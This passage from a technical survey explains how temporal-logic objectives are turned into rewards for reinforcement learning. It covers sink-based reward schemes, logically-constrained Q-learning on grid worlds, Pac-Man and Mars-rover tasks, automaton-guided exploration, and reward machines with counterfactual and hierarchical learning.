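Suppose an automaton accepts a run if it visits at least one of two states, q₁ and q₂, only finitely often. One policy keeps returning to q₁ and avoids q₂, while another does the reverse. Both satisfy the requirement with certainty, so a sound reward has to make both optimal. With discounted or average rewards, an agent that chooses at random between two optimal policies at every step is also following an optimal policy. But this agent visits both q₁ and q₂ infinitely often, so it satisfies the requirement with probability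 0.

Extra memory removes the obstacle. For a requirement like the one with two goals, the same paper gives an automaton with one more state. A run is accepted if it visits this state only finitely often, and this one condition covers both ways of succeeding. The result is a parity automaton, a type for which sound rewards exist, but converting a Rabin automaton into one can increase its size factorially. The translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses finite memory for the same purpose.

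### Reaching a sink instead of collecting rewards

The repair in Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and form the product with the environment.
2. Add a new state, the sink, which the agent can never leave. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, send it to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and let it continue as before with probability ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1.
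3. Give a reward only for reaching the sink, so that the learner maximises the probability of getting there.

The first step solves the problem in the grid with two goals. A Büchi automaton has no Rabin pairs, so the designer doesn't have to choose one before training. After the agent's first move, the automaton can guess that the agent will stay in whichever goal it has reached. Logically-constrained Q-learning, a method from the same period, also uses limit-deterministic automata.

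The sink solves the problem posed by the risky action. A run with n accepting transitions avoids the sink with probability ζⁿ. With ζ = 0.99, this probability is about 37% after 100 accepting transitions and 0.004% after 1,000. A run that makes progress forever therefore reaches the sink with probability 1, however slow the progress. In the second counterexample, the safe policy reaches the sink with probability 1 and the risky policy with probability p, which are exactly their satisfaction probabilities.

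The two probabilities can differ when a run passes some accepting transitions and then fails, because it may fall into the sink before it fails. Hahn and colleagues bound the difference:

satisfaction probability ≤ sink probability ≤ satisfaction probability + (1 − ζ) · f

Here f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the group of states where it will stay. Suppose one policy satisfies a formula 80% of the time and its failed runs contain no accepting transitions. A second policy satisfies it 70% of the time, but each of its failed runs contains 20 accepting transitions. With ζ = 0.9, the second policy reaches the sink about 96% of the time, so the learner wrongly prefers it. With ζ = 0.99, it reaches the sink about 75% of the time, and the learner ranks the two correctly.

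The main theorem follows from this bound. For every environment and formula, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. The product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Any ζ with (1 − ζ) · f < δ is sufficient, where f is now its largest value over these policies.

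Like the thresholds for the discount factor, the threshold for ζ depends on unknown transition probabilities. But if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because a policy with any chance of failing for good reaches the sink with probability below 1.

### The "deferred" experiment

Hahn and colleagues tested the method with Mungojerrie, a program that trains a policy and then passes it to a model checker, which has full access to the environment and calculates the exact satisfaction probability. They could therefore tell whether the policy was correct as well as whether learning had settled. On 21 small models, including both counterexamples and the grid and traffic problems from 2014, the learned probabilities matched the model checker's. The highest achievable probability was 0.5 in one model, 0.823 in another and 1 in the rest.

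One of these models, called "deferred", shows how much the choice of ζ can matter in practice. The agent chooses once between two chains of states, a and b. Chain a has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a region without any, so it never satisfies the formula. Chain b has no accepting transitions until its final region, where the agent can take them forever. The correct policy is to choose b, which satisfies the formula with certainty.

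For each value of ζ, the experimenters ran Q-learning five times, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each. When ζ was low, the agent almost always fell into the sink while it was still on chain a. The learner therefore estimated the same value for both chains, and Mungojerrie chose between them at random, which gave the computed policy a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimate for chain a fell. Once it was clearly below the estimate for chain b, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for chain a continued to fall and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

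Chain b is strictly better for every ζ, but the difference can be too small for a learner to detect. If chain a had 20 accepting transitions, the agent would reach the sink from it with probability 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5 and about 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999. A learner with finite data can distinguish chain b's probability of 1 from 0.002 but not from 0.999999.

However, a high ζ makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, even an agent that took an accepting transition at every one of 80 steps would reach the sink in only about 0.8% of episodes, which is about 160 rewards in 20,000 episodes.

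### Rewards that arrive earlier

To address these late rewards, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the sink but give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the agent falls into the sink. This resembles the count of accepting transitions that failed in the second counterexample. The difference is that the sink now limits how much the agent can collect. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent can enter the sink only once, so

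expected total reward = sink probability / (1 − ζ)

Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the theorem still holds. With ζ = 0.99, any run that would make progress forever collects 100 points on average, whether it makes progress at every step or every tenth step. In the second counterexample with p = 0.9, the safe policy is worth 100 and the risky one 90.

The designer can instead remove the sink and shrink the rewards, so that successive accepting transitions earn 1, ζ, ζ² and so on. Future rewards shrink only when the agent earns one, so it loses nothing by progressing slowly. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a similar scheme with two linked discount factors, one for accepting transitions and one for all others. The version with ζ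 needs only one parameter to make the reward match the formula.

Earlier rewards do not always make learning easier. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, compared four schemes in 207,900 runs of Q-learning on 11 models. For each scheme they first picked the settings with the highest estimated reward, as a user without a model of the environment would have to, and then took the fastest of these. The model checker showed how often this led to a policy more than 1% below the best satisfaction probability:

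| Reward scheme | Models where the chosen setting fell short | Time on a grid with random wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on reaching the sink | 6 of 11 | 52 seconds |
| 1 per accepting transition, with the sink | 7 of 11 | 57 seconds |
| 1, ζ, ζ² … without the sink | 2 of 11 | 4 seconds |
| 1 per accepting transition, no sink | 0 of 11 | 68 seconds |

The times are for the fastest settings that passed the model checker's test. On some other models, the plain sink reward took less time than the shrinking rewards.

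Adding a reward at every accepting transition while keeping the sink did poorly because Q-learning overestimated the value of the starting state by a factor of up to about 3.5. The discount factor was 0.99999, which is almost no discounting. Without discounting, the Q-value of an action that leaves the agent in the same state can rise to match a chance overestimate for another action, and later experience never lowers it.

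The last row of the table is more surprising because it uses the reward that favours the wrong policy in the second counterexample. The agent still learned the correct policy on that counterexample, which was among the 11 models. Since the wrong policy has the highest reward, Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not yet converged, which means that more training could have made the policy worse.

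The choice of automaton matters as well, even among automata that accept the same runs. An experiment in *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) used the formula F G x ∨ G F y, and chance decided which of two long chains the agent entered. On one chain the agent saw x many times and then only y, and on the other the order was reversed. One automaton made it easy for the agent to commit too early to the guess that x would stay true. After 2,000 episodes, policies learned with that automaton usually satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, while an equivalent automaton reliably led to policies that satisfied it with probability 1.

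## Logically-constrained Q-learning in grid worlds and Pac-Man

In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) also take rewards from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, but without a sink. Their method, LCRL, keeps a list of the accepting states the agent still has to visit and rewards the agent for reaching one. They tried it on slippery grids and Pac-Man, where ordinary Q-learning failed. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) extended LCRL to continuous states. The journal version, which has the same title (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), narrowed the claim about when the learned policy is correct.

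### How the algorithm works

The automata in LCRL can have several sets of accepting states, and a run must visit every set infinitely often. For G F a ∧ G F b, one set corresponds to visits to A and the other to visits to B. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. The program translates the formula into an automaton and puts all the accepting sets on a list, called the accepting frontier.
2. The agent starts an episode in the initial state of the environment, with the automaton in its own initial state. In each pair (s, q) it usually takes the action with the largest Q-value and sometimes a random one.
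3. The program reads the labels of the new state s′ and moves the automaton from q to q′. It stores only the current automaton state, so it never builds the full product.
4. If q′ belongs to a set on the frontier, the agent receives a fixed positive reward. Otherwise it receives 0. The program then takes that set off the list, and if it was the last one left, puts all the others back.
5. The program updates the entry for (s, q) and the chosen action with the ordinary Q-learning rule.
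6. The episode ends when the automaton enters a part from which it can never accept, or after a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the agent has to keep visiting both A and B forever. Its first visit to A earns a reward, but further visits to A earn nothing until it has been to B. If it stays at A, it collects only one reward, so it has to keep alternating between A and B to keep earning rewards.

If the automaton has only one accepting set, the 2018 rule, taken literally, leaves the list empty after the first visit, and the rewards stop. In the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues added a condition that keeps a single set on the list permanently. They also argue that, for the automata their translation produces, the current automaton state determines what is on the list. Q-learning needs this because the table has no entry for the list and the reward must depend only on the state and action.

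### A constraint that acts through the reward

LCRL makes the formula part of the expected reward, which is why Hasanbeig and colleagues say it is not a constrained-MDP method. The agent has no second objective to maximise within limits set by the formula. LCRL also removes no actions, so the agent can still break the formula, despite the word "constrained" in the method's name.

The formula constrains learning in a weaker sense. Only runs that satisfy it can earn rewards forever, and an episode stops as soon as the automaton reaches a state from which the formula cannot be satisfied. The agent therefore spends little time exploring what happens after a violation, but it has to commit violations to learn that they lead to no reward. A robot will drive into unsafe cells during this training, possibly many times.

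In their 2018 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues also use "satisfy" in an unusually weak sense: a policy satisfies a formula if its satisfaction probability is above 0. Their first theorem, that the method finds a satisfying policy if one exists, would therefore hold even if the policy got a robot to its target only once in a thousand runs. In a separate theorem, they make the stronger claim that the policy has the highest achievable satisfaction probability.

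### The grid worlds

The grid experiments use two 40×40 grids and one 3×3 grid. The robot can move in four directions or stay. Its chosen action has its intended effect 85% of the time, and otherwise the robot ends up in a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. In the formulas below, t is the target, u is an unsafe cell and p is an area to visit before the target.

| Task | Formula | Grid | Training |
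|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target safely and stay | F t ∧ G (t → G t) ∧ G (u → G u) | Both 40×40 grids | 200 episodes, 400,000 iterations |
| Visit p first, then the same | F (p ∧ F t) ∧ G (t → G t) ∧ G (u → G u) | Both 40×40 grids | 200 episodes, 400,000 iterations |
| Eventually stay at the target | F G t | 3×3 grid | 20 episodes, 1,000 iterations |

The part G (u → G u) requires a robot that enters an unsafe cell to stay in one forever, but it doesn't by itself forbid the robot from entering. The rest of the formula requires the robot to reach the target and remain there. Since no cell is both a target and unsafe, a run that ever enters an unsafe cell can't satisfy the whole formula.

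Each large grid has 1,600 cells. The automata for the first and second formulas have three and four states, so the products have up to 4,800 and 6,400 states. The learned policies led the robot around the unsafe cells to the target, passing through p where the formula required it. On one of the large grids, the length of the robot's path under the second formula took almost 400 episodes to settle, about twice as many as the table gives. In 2019 Hasanbeig and colleagues added that standard Q-learning had not found a stable, optimal policy for the grid.

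LCRL also estimated the satisfaction probability while it learned. It counted how often each action led to each state. Every state's estimate started at 1, or at 0 if the automaton could no longer accept, and LCRL repeatedly replaced it with the highest average next-state estimate among the available actions. On a large grid and on the 3×3 grid, the estimates matched the exact values from the model checker PRISM.

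This calculation can be wrong elsewhere because it measures the chance of avoiding rejection. A robot in a closed room with no target can wait forever without the automaton rejecting the run, so the estimate would stay at 1 even though the chance of reaching a target is 0.

The journal version estimates the probability from the Q-values instead. On 18 of 20 small tasks that PRISM could solve, the average estimate from ten training runs was within about 0.05 of the exact maximum. The two exceptions were grids where the robot had to visit four regions in order while avoiding unsafe ones. On one of these, with 400 states, the exact value was 0.972 but the average estimate was 0.735 with a standard error of 0.235, so some of the ten runs must have ended far from the exact value.

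One possible reason is that the learning rate stayed at 0.9 throughout these table-based experiments, although the convergence proof requires it to shrink. On a slippery floor, a constant rate this high makes each table entry depend mostly on the latest random outcome, so the entry keeps fluctuating.

### Pac-Man

The Pac-Man experiment starts from a difficult position with two pieces of food left and several ghosts, each of which chases Pac-Man with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves at random. Pac-Man has to eat both pieces, in either order, without being caught:

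F [(f₁ ∧ F f₂) ∨ (f₂ ∧ F f₁)] ∧ G (g → G g)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two pieces of food, and g means that a ghost has caught Pac-Man. This formula allows a ghost to catch Pac-Man after he eats the second piece, which doesn't matter if the game is already over. The later papers use the simpler G ¬g.

In 2018, Hasanbeig and colleagues reported that LCRL found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes and took about 25 steps to win. They put human performance at 23 steps against ghosts that move predictably. Ordinary Q-learning, with a positive reward for winning, won only occasionally and after a very large number of steps. In the 2019 paper, LCRL took 80,000 episodes to find a stable winning policy, and ordinary Q-learning never won.

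The comparison shows the value of memory more than the value of a reward derived from logic. In the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that both learners received a positive reward for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The difference was that the ordinary learner did not have the automaton's state. According to the 2019 paper, a state consisted of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, so it did not include which food was left. After eating one piece, the ordinary learner could not tell that it should now head for the other. A programmer writing a Pac-Man agent by hand would normally include the remaining food in the state, which would make the baseline much harder to beat.

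Nor does the stable policy win reliably. The journal version includes two sizes of the game:

| | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| States | 729,000 | 4,251,000 |
| Episodes until learning settled | 80,000 | 180,000 |
| Estimated chance of satisfying the formula | 0.290 | 0.282 |
| Training time | About 27 hours | About 62 hours |

PRISM timed out on both, so the highest achievable probability is unknown. An estimate of 0.29 may mean that the starting position is so bad that even the best player usually loses, that the learner settled on a poor policy, or that the Q-values for the start were still too low. A flat learning curve is consistent with all three.

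### What the tenfold saving compares

Hasanbeig and colleagues say that LCRL needed an order of magnitude fewer iterations than existing approaches, and Hasanbeig (2020) repeats the claim in a doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*. The figure comes from one small task, the 5×5 grid on which Sadigh and colleagues had tested their Rabin rewards. LCRL produced the same paths after 50 iterations instead of 600. This compares LCRL with another method based on temporal logic, not with ordinary Q-learning on a hand-written reward.

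Part of the reduction in iterations comes from replacing a six-state Rabin automaton with a three-state Büchi automaton, which cut the product from 150 states to 75. The iteration counts may also be in different units, since Sadigh and colleagues ran 600 trials of 200 actions each, while the pseudocode for LCRL counts every action as an iteration.

In a better test in the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues ran LCRL with both types of automaton on 29 tasks. On the 5×5 grid, learning took 500 episodes with the Büchi automaton and 1,000 with the Rabin automaton. Over the 24 tasks where both versions finished, the Rabin version needed between 1.7 and 5 times as many episodes. On the other five, including the larger Pac-Man game, only the Büchi version finished in the time allowed. The Büchi automaton's advantage tends to be larger for tasks with more stages, but it is usually well short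 of tenfold.

### From tables to continuous states

A Q-table needs a finite list of states, but a robot's position on open ground is a pair of real numbers. In the 2019 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks that estimate Q-values for positions the robot has never visited. They used a separate network for each automaton state and trained the networks backward from the accepting states, so that information about the reward spread to earlier stages. A single network with the automaton state as an extra input did poorly. They attributed this to the network treating some automaton states as closer together than others without any basis in the automaton.

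The experiments used satellite maps of two Martian canyons. A simulated rover starts at a random safe place and moves up to 2 km at a time in its chosen direction. It has to reach sites with possible signs of water while avoiding dangerous terrain. In Melas Chasma, it also has to visit one group of sites before another. The alternatives for comparison were a table that divides the map into cells, at different resolutions, and fitted value iteration, which estimates values at fixed points.

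| Method, Melas Chasma | Samples | Success in 100 trials | Expected discounted reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCRL with neural networks | 7,168 | 99% | 0.0203 | 96 s |
| Cells, resolution 0.4 km | 27,886 | 99% | 0.0015 | 1,732 s |
| Cells, resolution 1.2 km | 7,996 | 97% | 0.0104 | 273 s |
| Cells, resolution 2 km | No policy found | 0% | 0 | – |
| Fitted value iteration | 40,000 | 98% | 0.0133 | 4 s |

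The neural networks needed the fewest samples. Fitted value iteration was much faster to train, but it required sampling the outcomes of an action repeatedly from any chosen state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real rover.

The journal version adds continuous actions, again with separate networks for each automaton state. In one task, a cart must keep a pole upright while moving back and forth between two regions forever, a requirement of the form G F y ∧ G F g ∧ G ¬u. Learning took about 100 episodes, compared with 420 when using a Rabin automaton.

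Both papers also include Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and return to a door while avoiding a rolling skull. Random play almost never succeeds. In 2019, Hasanbeig and colleagues simplified the first room to just over 700,000 states, and their agent opened a door after 10,000 episodes. To speed up learning, they copied Q-values between skull positions, always keeping the larger value. As a result, a jump that is safe when the skull is far away can also receive a high value when the skull is close. The convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover such copying.

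### When the learned policy is correct

According to the 2018 theorem, if a formula can be satisfied, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying it. The proof is meant to hold for any discount factor. It relies on the claim that a policy's discounted reward is a constant times its probability of reaching a region where it can succeed forever, so maximising one would maximise the other.

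But the factor is not the same for every policy, because it depends on how long the agent takes to reach the reward. In the Mars results, the neural networks and the finest cells both succeeded in 99% of trials, yet the expected reward was more than 13 times higher for the networks. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.0203 if it is about 37 steps away and 0.0015 if it is about 62 steps away. The expected reward therefore mostly measured how soon the rover arrived, but Hasanbeig and colleagues took the higher value as a sign of a higher satisfaction probability.

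In the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues claim only that the policy that maximizes the discounted reward is correct for some discount factor close enough to 1. They also discount only when the agent earns a reward, as in the scheme that gives rewards of 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, with η in place of ζ.

As with the sink, a run that makes some progress and then fails gets part of the credit for success. If J is the number of rewards that a failed run earns and r is the size of each reward, multiplying the expected total by (1 − η) / r gives

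satisfaction probability + failure probability × average of (1 − ηᴶ) over failed runs

The second term is the error. For a task such as reaching a target and staying there, failed runs usually earn no reward, so J = 0 and the error is zero for every η. In repeated tasks, a run can earn rewards before it fails. With η = 0.95, which the journal version uses for the 5×5 grid, an agent that earned 14 rewards by moving between A and B before entering the forbidden area would still get 51% of the credit for a successful run. Raising η to 0.999 would reduce this to about 1.4%.

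As with ζ, how high η must be depends on unknown transition probabilities. In Alur and colleagues' terms, the translation is not optimality-preserving for a discount factor chosen in advance. The 2023 theorem includes this limitation, which was missing from the 2018 proof.

Without a discount between rewards, waiting has the same value as moving toward the target whenever the agent can wait safely. A policy that always broke the tie by waiting would never reach the target, even if its Q-values were exactly right. The optimal policy in the journal version chooses at random among all tied actions, so in theory the agent eventually makes the moves that lead to the target. Random tie-breaking is less dependable with a learned Q-table, because small errors usually remove the tie.

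The theorem also doesn't extend to the neural networks. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that convergence guarantees for such methods are not well developed, and they do not estimate how far the resulting policies fall short of the best one. For the Mars rover, the evidence that the policy is correct comes from the 100 test trials.

### Exploring toward progress in the automaton

LCRL gives no reward until the automaton reaches an accepting state, so an agent may explore for a long time before it learns anything. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) use the automaton to choose where the agent explores, without changing the reward.

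They first remove automaton transitions that are physically impossible, such as those that require the robot to be in two places at once. Then, for each automaton state, they find the smallest number of remaining transitions needed to reach an accepting state. For "visit A and then B", this distance is 2 at the start and 1 after the robot visits A.

During learning, the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it explores, sometimes with a random action and sometimes with a biased action, the one that seems most likely to lead to a smaller distance. To find the biased action, the program estimates the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's experience. The program is given the location each proposition refers to, but it has to learn how to get there.

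In a made-up example, a robot starts at the closed end of a corridor, ten cells from the goal, and can move one cell left or right at each step. Moving at random, it takes 100 steps on average to first reach the goal. If the program has already learned where each action leads, and the robot takes the action the bias favors three-quarters of the time and moves at random otherwise, the average falls to about 13.

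In Kantaros and Wang's experiments, the method needed fewer samples than random exploration and two standard alternatives. One favours actions with high estimated values, but these estimates can be badly wrong early in training. The other favours actions the agent has rarely tried, whether or not they help with the task. The method's advantage grew with the size of the product.

Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The bias changes which experience the agent collects but not the reward or the update rule, so the table converges to the same values. If the estimated transition probabilities are wrong, the agent explores in unhelpful directions and learning takes longer. In methods that compute the policy itself from an estimated model, such errors can make the final policy wrong. If the reward favours the wrong policy, the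 agent will still converge to that policy, and the bias will make it do so sooner.

### Rewarding progress in the automaton

A designer can also direct exploration by giving extra rewards for intermediate steps. Kantaros and Wang warn that this can make the learned policy suboptimal for the original task and undermine its probabilistic guarantees.

Suppose the agent has to visit A and then B, and the designer gives one point for each. One route always reaches A but reaches B only half the time, for an average of 1.5 points. Another reaches both places 70% of the time and neither otherwise, for an average of 1.4. The agent learns the first route, although the second is more likely to satisfy the formula.

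Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking back what it pays out. The designer assigns a number Φ(q), called a potential, to each automaton state q. When the automaton moves from q to q′, the agent receives an extra

γ Φ(q′) − Φ(q)

Over a whole run with a constant discount factor, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ at the start, which is the same for every policy. So the ranking of policies doesn't change, and Q-learning still converges to a policy that is best for the original reward.

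In the A–S–B corridor, the reward of 1 for visiting A and then B is worth 0.81 at the start with γ = 0.9. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 0.5 while the agent is waiting for B and to 0 otherwise. The agent then receives 0.45 on reaching A, −0.05 on returning to S and 0.5 on reaching B. The discounted total is still 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81, but the agent gets its first useful signal after one action instead of three.

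The cancellation is less reliable with the discounting in the journal version of LCRL. Rewards don't shrink while the agent waits, so an agent that visits A and never goes to B keeps its 0.5 forever. One policy might do this every time, while another completes the task 40% of the time and otherwise never reaches A. The agent would then learn the first policy, which never satisfies the formula. The designer can prevent this by ending every episode after a limited number of steps and setting the potential to 0 at the end, so that an agent that stalls loses the 0.5.

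## Reward machines: quick hierarchical learning against optimal learning

The sink method and LCRL both build an automaton from a formula and then need a rule that turns its accepting states or transitions into rewards. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that outputs the rewards itself, so it needs no such rule. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that someone has to program every reward function, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner. A learner that can see the stages of a task can use them to learn faster, but one way of doing so removes the guarantee of finding the best policy.

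### Fetching coffee

Their running example is a robot on a small office grid. It has to fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on any decoration, since that breaks it. The reward machine for this task has four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |
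| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | Failed | 0 |

After any other event the machine stays where it is and outputs 0. "Delivered" and "failed" are terminal.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states, and two functions. The function δᵤ gives the next machine state from the current one and the labels that are true after the robot's action, and δᵣ gives the reward. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns a number for each machine state and set of labels, as in the table. In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function over the environment's states and actions, so the designer can also penalize the robot for, say, using too much force.

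A machine with one state can express any ordinary reward function. With more states, the reward can also depend on the past, but only through patterns that a regular expression can describe. A reward machine can't count without limit, for example.

### From a formula to a reward machine

A designer who would rather write a formula can have a program build the machine. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, do this for several languages, including a version of LTL for finite runs. A finite run has a last step, so even "always" has a definite answer when the run ends. The designer supplies pairs of a reward and a formula, and the construction has two steps:

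1. Translate each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts exactly the finite runs that satisfy it.
2. Run all the automata side by side. After every step, output the sum of the rewards whose automata are in an accepting state.

For the coffee task, the formula with reward 1 is

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G (coffee → G (office ↔ final))

where "final" is true only at the last step of the run. The third part is there because the machine checks the formula after every step, on the run so far. Without it, a robot that delivered the coffee and stayed in the office would earn another point at each step. With it, the robot is in the office at a step that is no longer the last, so the formula becomes false after the first delivery.

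The machine can be large because each automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of its formula, and the combined machine can have as many states as the product of the automata's state counts. For example, three formulas with four-state automata can require 64 states.

The construction doesn't extend to all of LTL, because a requirement such as G F a has no last step at which to give the reward. Alur and colleagues prove more broadly that if the environment stays fixed and its transition probabilities are unknown, some LTL formulas have no optimality-preserving translation into a reward machine with discounted rewards. A policy that is optimal for a reward machine may therefore not have the highest probability of satisfying the formula. In the office grid, where moves always succeed, the optimal policy delivers the coffee in the fewest steps and with certainty, so it does have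 the highest satisfaction probability.

### Learning from steps that did not count

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is ordinary Q-learning on the product, with one entry for each environment state s, machine state u and action a:

Q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, b) ]

Product learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, but it wastes experience. Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has coffee. It learns only that this didn't help it get coffee, though it could also have used the same steps to learn how to reach the office, which it will need to know later.

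Counterfactual learning uses these steps. The machine state affects the reward but not how the robot moves, so the program can work out what would have happened in every other machine state. For each machine state ū, it looks up the reward r̄ and next machine state ū′ that the same labels would have produced, and updates that entry too:

Q(s, ū, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max Q(s′, ū′, b) ]   for every ū

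The 2018 paper calls this method Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) and keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. The 2020 version, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses a single Q-function that takes the machine state as an input. When the Q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains one larger network for all of them.

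Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular counterfactual learning also converges to an optimal policy under these conditions. Watkins and Dayan's proof still applies because each imagined step has the same transition probabilities as a real one.

### Learning one stage at a time

Hierarchical learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task up instead. It learns a separate subpolicy, called an option, for each transition between machine states, such as "no coffee" to "has coffee". An option runs until the machine changes state. Its table Qₑ has entries for environment states and actions only:

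Qₑ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qₑ(s, a) + α · [ rₑ + γ · max Qₑ(s′, b) ]

Here rₑ is the machine's reward plus a bonus if the machine makes the intended transition. A designer can also add a penalty for causing a different transition. When the option ends, the program drops the max term, so later events don't affect the option's values. HRM updates all the options after every step, so it reuses experience as CRM does.

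A second table decides which option to run next. If option e started in (s, u), ran for k steps, collected a discounted reward R and ended in (s′, u′), the update is

Q(s, u, e) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, u, e) + α · [ R + γᵏ · max Q(s′, u′, e′) ]

Counting passes shows why this can be quick. Suppose a robot has to visit four places in order, each ten steps after the last, and receives a reward of 1 at the end. As in the warehouse example, the tables start at zero, the learning rate is 1 and the robot repeats the correct route. Product Q-learning needs 40 passes before any value reaches the first step. HRM gives a bonus at the end of each stage and trains the four options at the same time, so ten passes are enough. The upper table covers only four decisions on this route, and learning them takes four passes.

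Counterfactual updates save time when the robot does useful things in the wrong order, as it often does while exploring. They would not reduce the 40 passes, because a robot that already visits the places in order learns nothing extra from updating as if the machine were in other states.

### Two coffee machines

HRM can settle on a worse policy because each option ignores the rest of the task. Suppose the office has two coffee machines. The near one is two steps from the start and ten steps from the office. The far one is four steps from the start and three steps from the office. With γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

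| | Near machine | Far machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to coffee | 2 | 4 |
| Steps from there to the office | 10 | 3 |
| Total steps | 12 | 7 |
| Bonus of 1 for coffee, valued at the start | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Value of holding coffee there, in the product | 0.387 | 0.81 |
| Value of the whole route at the start | 0.314 | 0.531 |

The coffee option earns the same bonus at either machine, so it converges to the near one. Product and counterfactual learning base the value of coffee on what the robot can still earn with it. That is more than twice as much at the far machine, so both methods converge to the seven-step route.

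More training doesn't help HRM. The upper table can select the option of fetching coffee but not which machine to use, because both coffee machines cause the same transition. A designer who foresaw the problem could split "has coffee" into two states, one for each machine. HRM would then have an option for each and would learn to select the far one. But the designer would have to notice that the choice of machine matters, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

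Both routes satisfy the formula with certainty, so the hierarchical policy here is correct but slow. It would no longer be correct if each step had a 2% chance of breaking a decoration, because the near route would then succeed about 78% of the time and the far route about 87%. If the near machine were in a room whose door locked behind the robot, the hierarchical policy would never deliver coffee.

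In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) study hierarchical learning with average rewards and a given set of options. Under assumptions about how the environment mixes, the mean squared error of the Q-values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k iterations, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many iterations. This is the first such rate for hierarchical learning with reward machines. The learner converges to the best policy among those that choose between the given options. If the coffee option always goes to the near machine, the learner still ends up with the 12-step route, even with a faster algorithm.

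The rate also assumes that each iteration updates every table entry using fresh samples from every state. A simulator can provide these samples, but a robot cannot because it has to move from one state to the next.

### The learning curves

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with product Q-learning and two hierarchical methods. One hierarchical method had an option for every event, and the other used the reward machine to exclude useless options. One test environment was a Minecraft-like grid where the agent gathers materials and makes objects from them. In another, water world, the agent must touch bouncing coloured balls in certain orders. Positions and speeds in water world are continuous, so the methods used neural networks there instead of tables.

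| Domain | Training steps | Runs | QRM | Hierarchical methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 4 tasks | 50,000 | 30 | Optimal on every task | Settled on worse policies |
| Minecraft-like grid, 10 tasks | 1 million | 3 on each of 10 maps | Best of the methods | Settled on worse policies |
| Water world, 10 tasks | 2 million | On 10 maps | Best of the methods | Well below QRM |

Product Q-learning did not find an optimal policy for the office within the 50,000 steps. On the two grids, QRM learned about as quickly as the hierarchical methods and performed better by the end.

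These curves show the discounted reward divided by the best possible discounted reward, a measure that makes small differences between policies look large. In the 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that if the best policy takes 100 steps, one that takes 104 scores 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8. They therefore switched to the average reward per step, which gives 0.96 in both cases.

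With the new measure and options taken directly from the reward machine, HRM learned faster than CRM at first in the office but still ended lower, based on the median over 60 runs. When the robot had only one task, to deliver both coffee and mail, CRM again overtook HRM, though its lead over product learning was smaller. On the Minecraft-like grid, with six runs on each of ten maps, product learning made so little progress that Toro Icarte and colleagues called it hopeless. CRM also ended highest in water world, with two runs on each of ten maps.

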